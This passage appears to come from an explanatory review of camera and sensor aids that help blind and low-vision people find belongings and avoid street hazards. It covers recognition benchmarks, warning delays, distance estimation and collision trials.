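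How much each possibility matters depends on the room, but an example with invented numbers shows why a better detector may not help much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the keys are on the counter. If they are, there is a 20% chance that something covers them, a 20% chance that they are outside the picture and a 60% chance that they are in plain view, where the detector finds them 85% of the time. The chance of a "not found" result is then 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.745, and a better detector could reduce only the 0.045. After a "not found", the chance that the keys are elsewhere is 0.5 ÷ 0.745 = 67%, so about one time in three they are still on the counter when the user goes to search another room.

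With a perfect detector, the 67% would rise only to 71%. If the user kept the original detector but photographed the entire counter, it would rise to 76%. If they also lifted the newspaper and anything else that could hide keys, it would rise to 87%. So in this example, telling the user where to point the phone and what to lift would help more than perfect recognition.

An app can't detect keys hidden under a newspaper, but it could tell some of these cases apart. Phones can track their own movement, so an app could work out which part of the counter the camera has covered and tell the user that it has not yet covered the left end. It could also mention a newspaper big enough to hide a bunch of keys. If something scored just below the threshold, the app could ask for a closer look before the user moves on.

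### Teaching a program one's own things

Teachable recognisers are trained to identify the user's own belongings. The user records a few photos or short videos of each object and names it. A neural network turns each photo or video frame into a list of numbers called an embedding, much as CLIP does. The program averages each object's embeddings into a prototype. When the user later points the camera at something, the program computes an embedding of the new picture and returns the name of the object with the closest prototype.

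Suppose the program turns each photo into a list of only two numbers. Two photos of the user's keys become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), so the prototype for the keys is their average, (0.8, 0.2). The prototype for the user's wallet is (0.2, 0.8). A new close-up of the keys becomes (0.7, 0.4). Its distance from the keys' prototype is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 and its distance from the wallet's is √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, so the program correctly labels the photo "keys".

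But the network summarises the whole picture, so a mug, a newspaper and a fruit bowl around the keys change the numbers. If they shift the list to (0.4, 0.6), the distance is 0.57 to the keys and 0.28 to the wallet, so the program outputs "wallet" even though nothing covers the keys and the photo isn't blurred.

A detector that picks the object with the closest prototype will always name something. Unless the developer sets a maximum distance, a user who points the camera at an empty counter will still hear the name of one of their belongings.

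#### The first recognisers that blind people trained

Kacorri's team took Inception, a Google network trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer on the user's photos instead of using prototypes. The same eight blind participants came to a lab and photographed 15 food and drink products about 30 times each, which took an average of 65 seconds per product. They then took five test photos of each product in a mixed-up order. The team also tested two sighted people in the same way.

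With 20 training photos per product, the blind participants' recognisers were right 76% of the time on average, with individual scores from 51% to 92%. The sighted people's recognisers scored 97% and 99.6%, but the higher score was from one of the researchers, who knew how the program worked.

The two weakest recognisers failed for different reasons. One participant held the phone high and slightly tilted, and none of their training photos of Diet Coke contained the can. Another took many training photos from unusual angles, such as the top of a can, to show the program the whole object. None of the test photos used those angles, and much of the training was wasted as a result.

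The most common mix-ups were between similar-looking products: apricot and mango sparkling water, dill and oregano, and ordinary and decaffeinated coffee. The recogniser trained by the sighted non-researcher also confused the two sparkling waters, so better photos alone won't fix this.

With only one training photo per product, blind participants did better with a recogniser that a sighted person had trained. But with 20 photos, six of the eight did better with a recogniser trained on their own photos, which had the same tilt, distance and framing as the photos they took later. This makes teachable recognisers one of the few designs in which a blind user's way of taking photos can help the program.

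Users still need to know when their training photos have missed the object. In *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) describe MYCam, an app they built that checks each training photo as the user takes it. It warns the user if the object is cropped or fills less than an eighth of the picture, if the photo is blurred, or if a hand is in view. It also reports how much the set of photos varies in background, distance and angle. Twelve blind people tried it at home. The feedback helped them take fewer cropped photos and more varied ones, but the gains in accuracy were uneven, and many found the training tedious.

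### ORBIT and its cluttered videos

Kacorri's lab photos each showed a single product. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested teachable recognisers on a larger scale and in real rooms, using blind and low-vision people's videos of their own belongings. The collection has 3,822 videos of 486 objects, of which 2,996 show the object alone and 826 show it among other things. The team asked for videos because a person who can't see the screen is more likely to catch the object in a moving shot than in a single photo.

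The benchmark copies the way people would use such an app. The program learns a person's objects from that person's clean videos, which show each object alone. It must then identify the object in every frame of new videos, either clean or cluttered. The 17 people in the test each had 5 to 12 objects, so random guessing would be right 8 to 20% of the time.

The team tested four methods, which did about equally well. These are the results for the prototype method.

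| Measure | Clean videos | Cluttered videos |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that the program named correctly | 65.2% | 50.3% |
| Videos in which the program's most frequent answer was correct | 81.9% | 59.9% |
| Share of the video that passed before the first correct answer | 7.6% | 14.9% |

Clutter lowered the per-frame score by 15 points and the per-video score by 22. CLIP, tested later on the same collection, also lost accuracy in clutter. The object was in the picture for about 95% of the average cluttered video, so poor aim explains little of the loss. Results also varied between users. For some, the program named only about a quarter of the cluttered frames correctly, so a new user can't predict much from the 50% average.

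Part of the problem was that the programs worked on images only 84 pixels wide. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) used images 224 pixels wide and a better network. The prototype method then correctly identified the object in 66.3% of cluttered frames and 72.9% of cluttered videos, compared with 91.2% of clean videos. This was a big improvement, but it still left a gap of about 18 points between clean and cluttered videos. The paper suggests that a program may need to find the object before trying to recognise it. The prototype method also learned a user's objects in under two seconds, while a method that retrained the last layer took more than two minutes.

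The winning entry in the 2022 ORBIT challenge, which Gu, Chi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition*, identified the object correctly in 71.7% of cluttered frames. The biggest gain, nearly three percentage points, came from making each user's prototypes more different from one another, which helps if someone owns two similar remote controls. Sampling training frames evenly across the whole video added 1.5 points, and removing training frames that seemed empty added only 0.1.

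That score is four years old, and newer image networks would probably beat it. Adapting them to one person has also become more efficient. In *Strong Baselines for Parameter Efficient Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, Basu, Massiceti and colleagues (2023) tuned large networks to new objects by changing less than 0.1% of their adjustable numbers, and reported that this worked better than retraining the whole network. A phone could therefore store a small set of changes for each user instead of another copy of the network.

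ORBIT's benchmark is also easier than a real search in two ways. Each video contains an object the program has learned, so the score, like that of the fifty-photo test in *VisionAssist*, doesn't measure false alarms. The ORBIT paper leaves scenes with none of the user's objects to future research. The program also only has to name the object, not locate it.

#### Find My Things and ORBIT-India

Find My Things, an app built on this kind of research, also locates the objects it has learned. India, Grayson and colleagues (2026) describe in *The ORBIT India Dataset* how a user teaches it. The user puts the object on a clear surface and holds the phone close to it. When the app detects the object, it plays a sound, and the user steps back while filming from different angles. Sounds and vibrations indicate whether the object is still in view. The model needs at least four of these short videos,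 and the team asked for six to allow for poor light or a hand in the way.

Most of the people who filmed the original ORBIT videos live in the UK or Canada. To collect examples from homes in India, a team there moved the app from the iPhone to Android, which more than 90% of Indian smartphone users have, and added instructions in Hindi. They asked people to film ten things that they often mislay. Two of the videos of each object showed it in its usual place among other things, such as a mug on a crowded counter. In the second half of 2023, twelve blind and low-vision people filmed 587 videos of 76 objects. Ten different objects each would have made 120. The team did not test a recogniser on the videos, so it isn't yet known how much they would improve one for Indian users.

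### One frame and a whole search

A program that recognises the keys in only half the frames could still be useful, because a moving camera gives it many chances. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would make one mistake, on average, before its first correct answer. That is about 0.2% of a cluttered ORBIT video of average length, which has about 457 frames and lasts 15 seconds. In the original test, the first correct answer took 14.9% of the video, or a little over two seconds.

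Frames from the same video tend to be wrong together. If the newspaper covers most of the keys in one frame, it covers them in the next 30. If errors were independent, the correct name would be the most frequent answer in nearly every video, since the wrong answers would be spread over several objects. It was the most frequent answer in only 60% of cluttered videos. For example, the program might get 75% of frames right in those videos and 12.5% in the others, which would average 50% (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 50).

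A developer can't work out how often a search will succeed from a detector's score per frame alone, because errors in successive frames may not be independent. Suppose a detector finds the keys in 80% of frames. If its errors were independent, it would miss them in three frames in a row only 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of the misses come from views in which the keys can't be recognised at all, so that 10% of searches start from such a view. The detector then misses the keys in three frames in a row about 10% of the time. Taking 300 frames from the same place would barely lower that figure, but moving the phone to one side might, because it changes what covers the keys.

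False alarms also add up over a search. A detector that gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of frames would have a 90% chance of giving at least one in 457 independent frames. An app can remove most isolated false alarms by waiting until it detects the keys in several frames in a row. This doesn't remove persistent ones, because a bottle opener that looks like keys from one angle will look like keys as long as the camera stays there. Waiting also makes the app miss keys that come into view only briefly.

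Even the two seconds before the first correct answer make the ORBIT programs look better than they would seem to a user, because the benchmark is scored using the correct answer, which a user doesn't have. Someone who points the camera at their keys and hears "wallet, wallet, keys, wallet" would probably conclude that the object is a wallet.

### From finding to reaching

Finding keys also means reaching them, which no benchmark of stored pictures can test. In *NaviSense*, Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a phone app to help with reaching. The user asks for something aloud, and a language model identifies the object they want. The phone sends a video frame to Moondream, a small vision-language model on a server, which returns the object's position in the picture. The phone uses its laser distance sensor to convert that position into a point in the room, and tracks the point as the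 user moves. It then guides the user to the object with spoken directions and with vibrations that quicken as the phone gets closer.

Twelve blind and low-vision people used the app to fetch a milk carton, a pack of party cups and a box of rotini pasta from a four-tier shelf that held eight products. The researchers rearranged the products at random. Each person also did the task with Be My AI and Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

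| Average result | Be My AI | Ray-Ban Meta glasses | NaviSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 85.7% | 55.9% | 95.4% |
| Time to locate the object | 48 seconds | 21 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time to reach it and pick it up | 16 seconds | 19 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Wrong objects touched | 2.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

NaviSense's clearest advantage over both rivals is in the last row, which shows how many wrong objects people touched. Someone using the Meta glasses touched more than four wrong objects when there were only seven to touch, so the glasses gave little help in choosing where to reach. The differences in reaching time were small enough to be chance. So was NaviSense's lead over the glasses in locating the object, under the stricter threshold used to account for multiple comparisons. The test was also fairly easy, because the product was always there and eight products on four shelves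 are tidier than most kitchen counters.

Sridhar's team separately tested the program in clutter, without users. They chose 25 things that blind people had told them they often look for, filmed eight-second videos of cluttered scenes, and took 200 frames from them. The program correctly reported whether the object was present in 190 frames, or 95%. It reported an absent object twice, once because it mistook penne for rotini, and missed an object that was there eight times, mostly because something covered it.

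This is better evidence about search than a test in which the object is always present. But the 95% combines how often the program finds an object that is there with how often it correctly reports that the object is absent, and a user would want to know these rates separately. The paper does not report how many frames contained the object. If half did, the program missed it in 8% of them. If only 40 did, it missed it in 20%.

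The paper's margin of error, 91 to 97%, also assumes that the 200 frames are independent. If they came from 25 scenes with eight frames each, and frames of the same scene had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 44 independent frames (200 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5)), and the margin would be about 84 to 99%.

#### Four minutes on the wrong side of the room

A test with camera glasses also found a large gap between a spoken description and continuous guidance. *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses* (Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2026) used an open-vocabulary detector that can run on the glasses or on a connected phone or computer. The wearer says what they want and looks around. Stereo tones indicate whether the object is to the left or right and higher or lower, and they change as the wearer's head moves. For example, participants had to grab a red bottle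 or reach an empty chair among distracting objects.

Tasks took an average of 53 seconds with this system and 126 seconds with Ray-Ban Meta glasses running Meta AI. Zandi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Meta AI's false statements about where things were, based on an analysis of what it told the participants. In one search, its directions kept a participant on the wrong side of the room for about four minutes.

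All five participants were sighted and blindfolded, and may have relied on the directions more than a blind person would. One blind person also used the glasses successfully while shopping for groceries, but this demonstration had no comparison. The four-minute search may also account for much of the gap. If the average for the Meta glasses came from only ten searches, that one search would have raised it by up to 24 seconds.

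The comparison also doesn't show that a detector on the device beats a vision-language model on a server, because NaviSense uses one on a server and its users did better with it than with the Meta glasses. Both successful systems keep giving directions while the user moves, which probably explains more of their advantage than where the computing happens.

Newer models should make fewer mistakes about position, but a user who gets a one-off description has to discover any mistake alone. Someone who hears that the red bottle is on the left may search there for minutes before asking again. A tone that changes as the head turns gives the wearer a new direction with every movement, so an error in one frame can disappear in the next. A persistent error, such as mistaking a bottle opener for keys, would still lead the wearer to the wrong place.

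## Warning of hazards in the street

Someone searching a kitchen counter for keys can take two minutes, because the keys stay where they are. A pedestrian keeps getting closer to a barrier while the program is working, so a correct name is useless unless it comes before they reach the barrier. The street is therefore the hardest test of the third premise, that naming objects in still images amounts to doing the user's task.

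### The time budget

A correct warning can come too late to help a pedestrian who uses a long cane. If the pedestrian walks at 1.2 metres a second and the detector recognises a barrier from 5 metres, the program takes a second to process the picture, the voice takes a second and a half to say "barrier ahead, five metres", and the pedestrian takes another second to understand and stop. In those 3.5 seconds the pedestrian covers 4.2 metres and ends up 0.8 metres from the barrier. A long cane reaches about a metre ahead, so its tip has already hit the barrier.

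The distance left is

distance at detection − walking speed × total delay,

so every second of delay costs 1.2 metres, whichever part of the system causes it. To stop the pedestrian two metres short of the barrier, the detector would have to recognise it from 6.2 metres.

Published processing times vary widely. The smart cane in *Vision Navigator* (2022) had 95% accuracy and a 4.82-second delay. Its accuracy was 87.68% outdoors. It was 96.4% for close obstacles and 86.8% for distant ones, but only distant obstacles leave time for a warning. The designers added a sensor-equipped shoe that alerts the user to anything at short range, including obstacles that the cane is too slow to report.

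*An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) describes a much faster cane, which runs a small detector on a very cheap computer. It takes 300 to 350 milliseconds from camera to result, including only 120 to 140 for the neural network. The program analyses one frame in three to keep the processor cool. A separate distance sensor checks for obstacles at a higher rate, so the cane can react to something ahead before the detector identifies it.

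The compact vision-language model that Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (*Small yet Assistive*, 2026) built for people with low vision is at the slow end. It takes 27.1 seconds to describe one frame on a mid-range Samsung phone and 1.7 seconds on a graphics processor in the cloud, not counting the time to send the picture there. The next table assumes detection at 5 metres and 2.5 seconds for speech and reaction, during which the person walks 3 metres. It also assumes that the 4.82 seconds is the delay for a single answer.

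| System | Processing time | Distance walked meanwhile | Distance left when the pedestrian stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost smart cane | 0.35 s | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Compact model, cloud processor | 1.7 s | 2.0 m | None |
| *VisionAssist* phone app | 2 to 4 s | 2.4 to 4.8 m | None |
| *Vision Navigator* cane | 4.82 s | 5.8 m | None |
| Compact model, on the phone | 27.1 s | 32.5 m | None |

When processing is this fast, speech is the largest remaining source of delay. Replacing a 1.5-second sentence with a 0.2-second beep or buzz cuts the distance the user walks during the warning by 1.6 metres, four times the distance walked while the low-cost cane recognises the object.

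Frame rate is a poor guide to delay. The depth camera in *A Computer Vision and Depth Sensor-Powered Smart Cane for Real-Time Obstacle Detection* (2025) records 30 frames a second, but this rate measures only how often a new picture arrives, not how long the system takes to respond. An app adds further delay if it waits for several detections in a row to avoid reporting isolated false alarms.

The figure of 1.2 metres a second suits a confident walker on a familiar route. In *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired*, Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues (2026) report that 13 blind and low-vision people walked at an average of 0.98 metres a second beside a sighted guide. Alone with a cane, in a corridor with obstacles, they walked at 68% of that speed, or about 0.67 metres a second. At that speed a person covers only 2.3 metres in the 3.5 seconds, which leaves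 2.7. A slow walker can get some use from a slow system, but a system that relies on people walking slowly makes the trip take longer.

### Judging distance

With a single camera, a program has to infer distance from the size or position of things in the picture. The common method multiplies an object's assumed real height by the camera's focal length and divides by the height of its box in the picture. The assumed height depends on the name the detector gives the object, so an unnamed object gets no distance and a misnamed one can get the wrong distance. For example, with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 1.2-metre barrier five metres away has a box 360 pixels tall. If the detector labels the barrier a bench, and the program takes benches to be 0.8 metres tall, it calculates a distance of 0.8 × 1,500 ÷ 360 = 3.3 metres.

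Another method estimates distance from the point where the object meets the ground. If the camera is 1.3 metres above the pavement and sees the foot of the barrier 14.6 degrees below the horizontal, the distance is 1.3 ÷ tan 14.6° = 5 metres. This works without identifying the object, but it assumes flat ground and a known camera angle. If the wearer leans forward three degrees and the program doesn't correct for it, the estimate becomes 6.3 metres. The method also fails for an overhanging branch, which doesn't touch the ground.

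A program can also skip distance and calculate the time left before a collision, because things on a collision course grow in the picture. At 5 metres the barrier is 360 pixels high. Half a second later, at 4.4 metres, it is 409 pixels high. The time left is

interval × earlier height ÷ growth = 0.5 × 360 ÷ 49 = 3.7 seconds,

which is how long a person walking at 1.2 metres a second needs to cover 4.4 metres. The formula contains no name, no real height and no focal length. Its weakness is that it relies on small differences. Between two neighbouring frames of a 30-frame video the barrier grows by only about 3 pixels, so an error of one pixel throws the answer off by a third, and the program has to track the object over a longer stretch.

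All three methods need enough pixels to work with. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Camera Configuration for Wearable Electronic Travel Aids Supporting Urban Mobility*, give a formula for the distance at which an object fills a chosen number of pixels:

distance = (object width ÷ 2) × (image width ÷ pixels needed) ÷ tan(half the viewing angle).

If an object must be at least 32 pixels wide in the image to be recognised reliably, a 30-centimetre-wide object reaches that size only within 1.2 metres of a camera with a 135-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide. That is about the reach of a cane. With a 120-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, the distance rises to 5.2 metres, provided the program doesn't shrink the picture first, as many detectors do. A barrier two metres wide fills 32 pixels from 11.5 metres away, even in a 640-pixel image with a 120-degree view.

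A narrower camera view puts more pixels on each object, but the object leaves the frame sooner as the pedestrian passes. Li's team simulated a walk down a street with viewing angles from 90 to 170 degrees and found that about 120 degrees was the best compromise.

#### What depth sensors add

A stereo depth camera has two lenses and measures how far an object shifts between their pictures. The object's distance is the focal length times the gap between the lenses, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 640 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, an object one metre away shifts by 32 pixels and one five metres away by 6.4. An error of half a pixel changes the measured distance by less than 2 centimetres at one metre and by about 40 at five metres. Stereo depth is therefore accurate at arm's length but much less so at the distances where a warning is most useful.

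Laser and infrared sensors detect obstacles by timing reflected light. Ultrasonic sensors time reflected sound, which takes about 29 milliseconds to reach a barrier five metres away and return. In *A Smart Walker for People with Both Visual and Mobility Impairment*, the prototypes with ultrasonic sensors or infrared depth cameras located obstacles most accurately. Those with ordinary cameras were accurate enough for a walking frame and could also identify the obstacles.

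Adding a depth sensor lets a device detect any solid object in a pedestrian's way, including those missing from the camera detector's list of objects. The depth sensor can't tell a parked bicycle from a road crew's barrier, though, and it can't detect a painted crossing or tell when a light is red.

### The hardest hazards

Most obstacles are nearer to the camera than the ground behind them, but the ground below a downward step is further away than level pavement would be. From a chest-worn camera 1.3 metres up, the line of sight to a point on the pavement two metres ahead is 2.39 metres long. If the pavement drops by 15 centimetres before that point, the line reaches the ground at 2.66 metres, and a depth sensor can detect the 27-centimetre difference. Steps further away are easier to confuse with the wearer's own movement. At four metres the same drop adds 48 centimetres, but so does a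 two-degree error in the camera's angle, and a walking person's chest tilts with every step.

A device can reduce this problem by fitting a surface to many ground points instead of relying on a single reading. It also needs a view of the ground, but a forward-facing camera may not capture the area close to the feet. Li and colleagues gave their chest-mounted prototype a separate downward-facing camera for kerbs and steps.

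Ultrasonic aids also miss some hazards. *An Extended Usability and UX Evaluation of a Mobile Application* describes NavCane, a cane with five ultrasonic sensors that 80 visually impaired people tested. It significantly reduced collisions with outdoor objects, but it detected descending stairs and slopes only in some conditions and could not recognise obstacles at head height.

Branches and other head-height hazards are the clearest case for an electronic aid. In the experiments of *The Flexible Action System*, blind people and sighted people who could not see the course walked towards obstacles using a cane, mouth clicks or both. Their collision rate was 0.52 for obstacles at head height and 0.23 for obstacles on the ground. Pittet and colleagues cite a survey of more than 300 blind and visually impaired people, 13% of whom reported a head injury at least once a month.

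The camera's position and angle strongly affect which street hazards it can detect. The depth camera on the 2025 smart cane tilts about 10 degrees downward to catch things on the floor. At that tilt, a camera mounted 0.9 metres up that sees 29 degrees above and below its centre line loses sight of a branch 1.7 metres off the ground when it is still 2.3 metres away. Unless the program remembers the branch, the warning stops for the last two seconds of the approach.

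#### Bicycles and cars

The time available to warn of a moving hazard depends on its closing speed. A cyclist coming head-on at 5 metres a second closes on the pedestrian at 6.2 metres a second, and so covers almost 22 metres of the gap during a 3.5-second delay. By the pixel formula, a cyclist 0.6 metres wide fills 32 pixels at 10.4 metres in the 1,920-pixel image. That leaves 1.7 seconds to detect the cyclist, warn the pedestrian and let them react. At 640 pixels it leaves just over half a second. A spoken warning can't work in either case, and even a buzz leaves the pedestrian time to do little more than freeze. A car at 50 kilometres an hour, which *ARAware* gives as an example of a fast and deadly hazard, travels 49 metres in 3.5 seconds.

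There is little time for a warning even at walking speed. In *A Wearable Assistive Device for Blind Pedestrians Using Real-Time Object Detection*, three people made 45 runs in three situations. In one, the wearer and two pedestrians walked towards each other, with the nearer pedestrian starting about two metres away. If both walked at 1.2 metres a second, they would meet in 0.8 seconds. Vehicles also come from the side, outside a forward camera's view, so the four-camera prototype has one camera facing left and one facing right.

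#### Lights and closures

Traffic lights need a narrower camera view than obstacles do. A pedestrian signal 30 centimetres wide on the far side of a 12-metre road covers 14 pixels in a 1,920-pixel image with a 120-degree view, less than half the minimum. A 74-degree view would give it 32 pixels, but Li and colleagues cite an earlier head-mounted crossing aid whose limited view made it difficult to keep the signal in the picture. Hwang and colleagues' training made SAM 3 far better at outlining pedestrian signals, but the pedestrian also needs to know the light's colour and whether it is for people or for cars. The light can also change while the voice is announcing its colour.

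Construction closures are less urgent. The system that Feng and colleagues built recognised barricades from ten metres when it faced them almost head-on, and at that distance a 3.5-second delay still leaves 5.8 metres. The useful part of the warning is the name of the obstacle, because the pedestrian must decide whether to walk round the barrier or cross the road, and a cane or a distance sensor doesn't help with that choice.

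#### Rain, glare and shadow

Weather and light can make a detector less reliable and its screen harder to see. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that highlights 21 kinds of outdoor object on the screen, such as kerbs, poles and vehicles. They used it for a week wherever they went, and it helped some of them notice tripping hazards and approaching objects. But the app had trouble recognising walkable paths when rain changed how surfaces looked, and when there were shadows, uneven light, or unusual markings and textures. Sunlight on the screen and reflections from wet ground also hid the highlights. Participants could not fully rely on the app, so they had to divide their attention between the phone and the street.

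A spoken or vibrating aid would avoid screen glare but would still have the same recognition errors. Ultrasonic and infrared sensors don't need daylight, but they can't detect painted markings, regardless of the weather.

### What recent models leave out

Vision-language models can name almost anything in a street, but they don't reliably mention all of it. Li and colleagues recorded 1,486 minutes of video on the pavements of Zhuzhou, in China, and had a compressed version of Qwen 3 VL, an open model with 30 billion parameters, list the hazards in each sampled frame. Vehicles, scooters, pedestrians, kerbs, bollards and poles were among the most common hazards in the 81,353 usable frames. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that the model usually named the type of hazard correctly but missed many hazards, so they had to compile the final list themselves. YOLOv7 showed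 the same pattern on the 90-object list, but a fixed vocabulary can't explain the omissions here because Qwen 3 VL doesn't have one.

Choudhary and colleagues tried to train a much smaller model, the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2, to mention hazards. They first fine-tuned it on descriptions that a larger model, Gemma 4, wrote for 9,646 videos. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for using direction words, for giving a distance that matched Gemma 4's description, and for including a caution where that description had one. They penalized phrases such as "appears to be". A final round of training used 50 selected descriptions.

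The researchers then counted how many of 458 new descriptions contained words of each kind.

| Kind of information | Original model | After all the training |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 77% | 96% |
| Directions | 29% | 100% |
| Distances | 45% | 100% |
| Moving hazards | 16% | 66% |
| Step changes | 4% | 5% |

These percentages are shares of descriptions that mention the subject, not detection rates. A figure of 5% for steps could be perfect if only one scene in twenty contains a step, but it is very poor if every scene contains one. Similarly, the 66% figure does not show that the moving hazards were real or that the model found two thirds of them. Most of that gain came in the last stage, when the figure rose from 17% to 66% after training on the 50 descriptions. So few examples are more likely to have taught the model to mention moving things than to detect them.

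The same caution applies to the distances. In the paper's four sample scenes, most objects are described as "approximately 1 meter" away. The larger model estimated the distances in the training descriptions visually, without sensor data. A language model that graded the descriptions gave them 2.42 out of 10 for accuracy, up from 1.09. Twenty sighted people who watched five demonstration videos rated the hazard alerts 3.5 out of 5.

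Choudhary's team attribute the result on steps to training videos that rarely show any. Most of those videos come from a collection filmed in people's homes. They conclude that the model is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate with safely. They plan to add a reward for mentioning steps and a separate check for invented hazards and distances. The check matters as much as the reward, because the reward could lead the model to mention steps more often without detecting more of them.

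Live video assistants should in principle suit the street better than still photos, but Google tells users of Guided vision not to rely on it for obstacles. Pittet's team compared two ways of helping 13 blind participants find a person standing two or three metres away in an empty room. One used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to give a single spoken description of where the person was. The other used a network on the device to give a clock direction and a distance, then a beep that seemed to come from the person for as long as the cameras could see them. Participants succeeded in 62% of attempts with the description and 79% with the beep. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but all 13 preferred the beep.

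### Trials that count collisions

A few researchers have measured how often pedestrians hit things. Pundlik, Moharrer and colleagues (2021), in *Home-Use Evaluation of a Wearable Collision Warning Device*, lent a chest camera to 31 people for four weeks. Pittet and colleagues tested two aids, NOA and BuzzClip, in a corridor. Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, worked with 29 pupils at two schools for the blind in India. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* describes the fourth trial, of a phone app called Mobilio. Everyone in the table had a cane or a guide dog in both conditions.

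| Device and setting | People | Contacts with the usual aid | Contacts with the device added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest camera, daily life | 31 | 13.8 per 100 hazards per hour (median) | 9.3 |
| NOA, indoor corridor | 13 | 2.92 body contacts (mean) | 1.62 |
| BuzzClip, same corridor | Same 13 | 2.92 body contacts (mean) | 3.54 |
| Smart Vision Glasses, school grounds | 29 | 4.28 collisions (mean) | 2.00 |
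| Smart Vision Glasses, outdoor circuit | Same 29 | 1.62 collisions (mean) | 0.62 |
| Mobilio, indoor obstacle course | 14 | Baseline with Google Maps | 41% fewer |

#### A chest camera at home

The trial by Pundlik and colleagues is the strongest of the four because people used the device on their own walks and the comparison was blinded. Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021) explains how the device works. A wide-angle camera on a backpack strap feeds a processor that analyzes how things move relative to each other in the image. The left wristband vibrates if something is on a collision course from the left, and both vibrate if it is straight ahead. The device does not warn about objects that the wearer will pass safely, however close they are.

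The device switched at random between an active mode and a silent one, in which it still detected hazards and recorded video but gave no warnings. Neither the participants nor the two reviewers who scored the videos knew which mode was on. A vibrating wristband does reveal the active mode, but participants couldn't tell from silence alone that the device was in silent mode. *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired* (Shaw, 2021) reports that the researchers had told participants the prototype might not warn them in some situations.

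The participants' median age was 61, and 19 of the 31 had light perception or less. Three used guide dogs and 28 used canes. They recorded 368 hours of walking, about 12 hours each. The medians in the table differ by a third. The hospital announced a 37% reduction, which matches the adjusted ratio of 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.73) in Modern Retina's *Researchers develop collision warning device for visually impaired patients*. Six people reported eight minor incidents, such as brushing against something, and nobody reported a serious one.

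The reviewers scored only the potential collisions that the device had detected, so a branch that the camera missed counts in neither mode. The trial shows that people hit fewer of the things the device can detect when it warns them. The effect on all their collisions is probably smaller, depending on how much the camera misses.

#### NOA and BuzzClip

NOA is a 1.3-kilogram device worn on the shoulders, with three depth cameras that cover 170 degrees across and up to 10 metres ahead. It signals obstacles with sounds played through headphones that leave the ears open. The sounds seem to come from the obstacle's direction, their pitch indicates its height and their rate indicates its distance. BuzzClip, which its maker has discontinued, is a small ultrasonic sensor that vibrates when something is one to three metres away.

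Each participant walked a 28-metre corridor in both directions with a cane alone, with the cane and NOA, and with the cane and BuzzClip, in an order that varied between people. Two cardboard boxes stood on the floor and two foam rolls hung at waist and head height, so each person passed eight obstacles per condition. NOA reduced contacts with the cane as well as the body, from 4.69 to 2.62.

Both devices slowed people down, from 68% of their preferred speed to 60% with NOA and 57% with BuzzClip. Slower walking alone probably doesn't explain why people hit fewer obstacles with NOA, since BuzzClip slowed them at least as much and they hit no fewer obstacles with it. Participants complained that BuzzClip's vibrations were weak and easy to confuse with those of the cane, and the device did not indicate an obstacle's height.

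Both devices were tested in easy conditions, in a straight, quiet corridor with nothing moving and a cord on the floor to follow. Participants had about 45 minutes of guided practice, so experienced users might lose less speed. Some reported that NOA's alerts came late or not at all. The study had 13 participants, and the difference between NOA and the cane alone was barely statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Biped Robotics, the company that makes NOA.

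#### Glasses at two schools in India

The glasses in the trial by Gogate and colleagues have a camera and a laser distance sensor, and announce obstacles and their distances by voice. The pupils, whose average age was 15, walked a 100-metre route inside the school and a 410-metre circuit outside in clear weather. With the glasses, they were 11% slower indoors and 8% slower outdoors.

These results look better than the others but are harder to trust. The paper calls the design a crossover, but it describes pupils walking with the cane first and the glasses later. If all the pupils did this, they knew the route better by the time they used the glasses. One definition of a collision also includes contact by the cane, which is often how the cane detects obstacles.

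The paper's two measures of collisions disagree. The average count outdoors fell from 1.6 on cane-only walks to 0.6, but a separate yes-or-no record of whether an obstacle collision happened rose from 0.1 to 0.6. If only one cane-only walk in ten included a collision, those walks would need about 16 collisions each to give the average of 1.6, so at least one of the measures can't be what its label suggests.

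#### Mobilio

The Mobilio app uses the phone's camera, GPS and motion sensors, and its laser sensor if it has one, to plan a walkable path and steer the user along it with beeps from the left or right. Raymond Liu, who led the work, found that most public collections of street pictures were taken from cars, and that standard models trained on them misclassify things that matter to pedestrians. Liu therefore trained a model on pictures taken from a walker's position to recognise pavements, crossings and roads. The app also measures how accurately users follow the beeps as they walk, and adjusts the sounds to suit each user.

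Fourteen volunteers from a centre for blind people in Massachusetts completed an outdoor route and an indoor obstacle course, once with a cane and Mobilio and once with a cane and Google Maps. Google Maps doesn't detect obstacles, so the indoor comparison was in effect with the cane alone. Outdoors, people finished about 13% faster with Mobilio. Harvard SEAS also reports that the app led people to their destination about as consistently as a human guide. The speed result comes from the outdoor route and the collision result from the indoor course, so the trial doesn't show that people walked faster and hit fewer obstacles at the same time.

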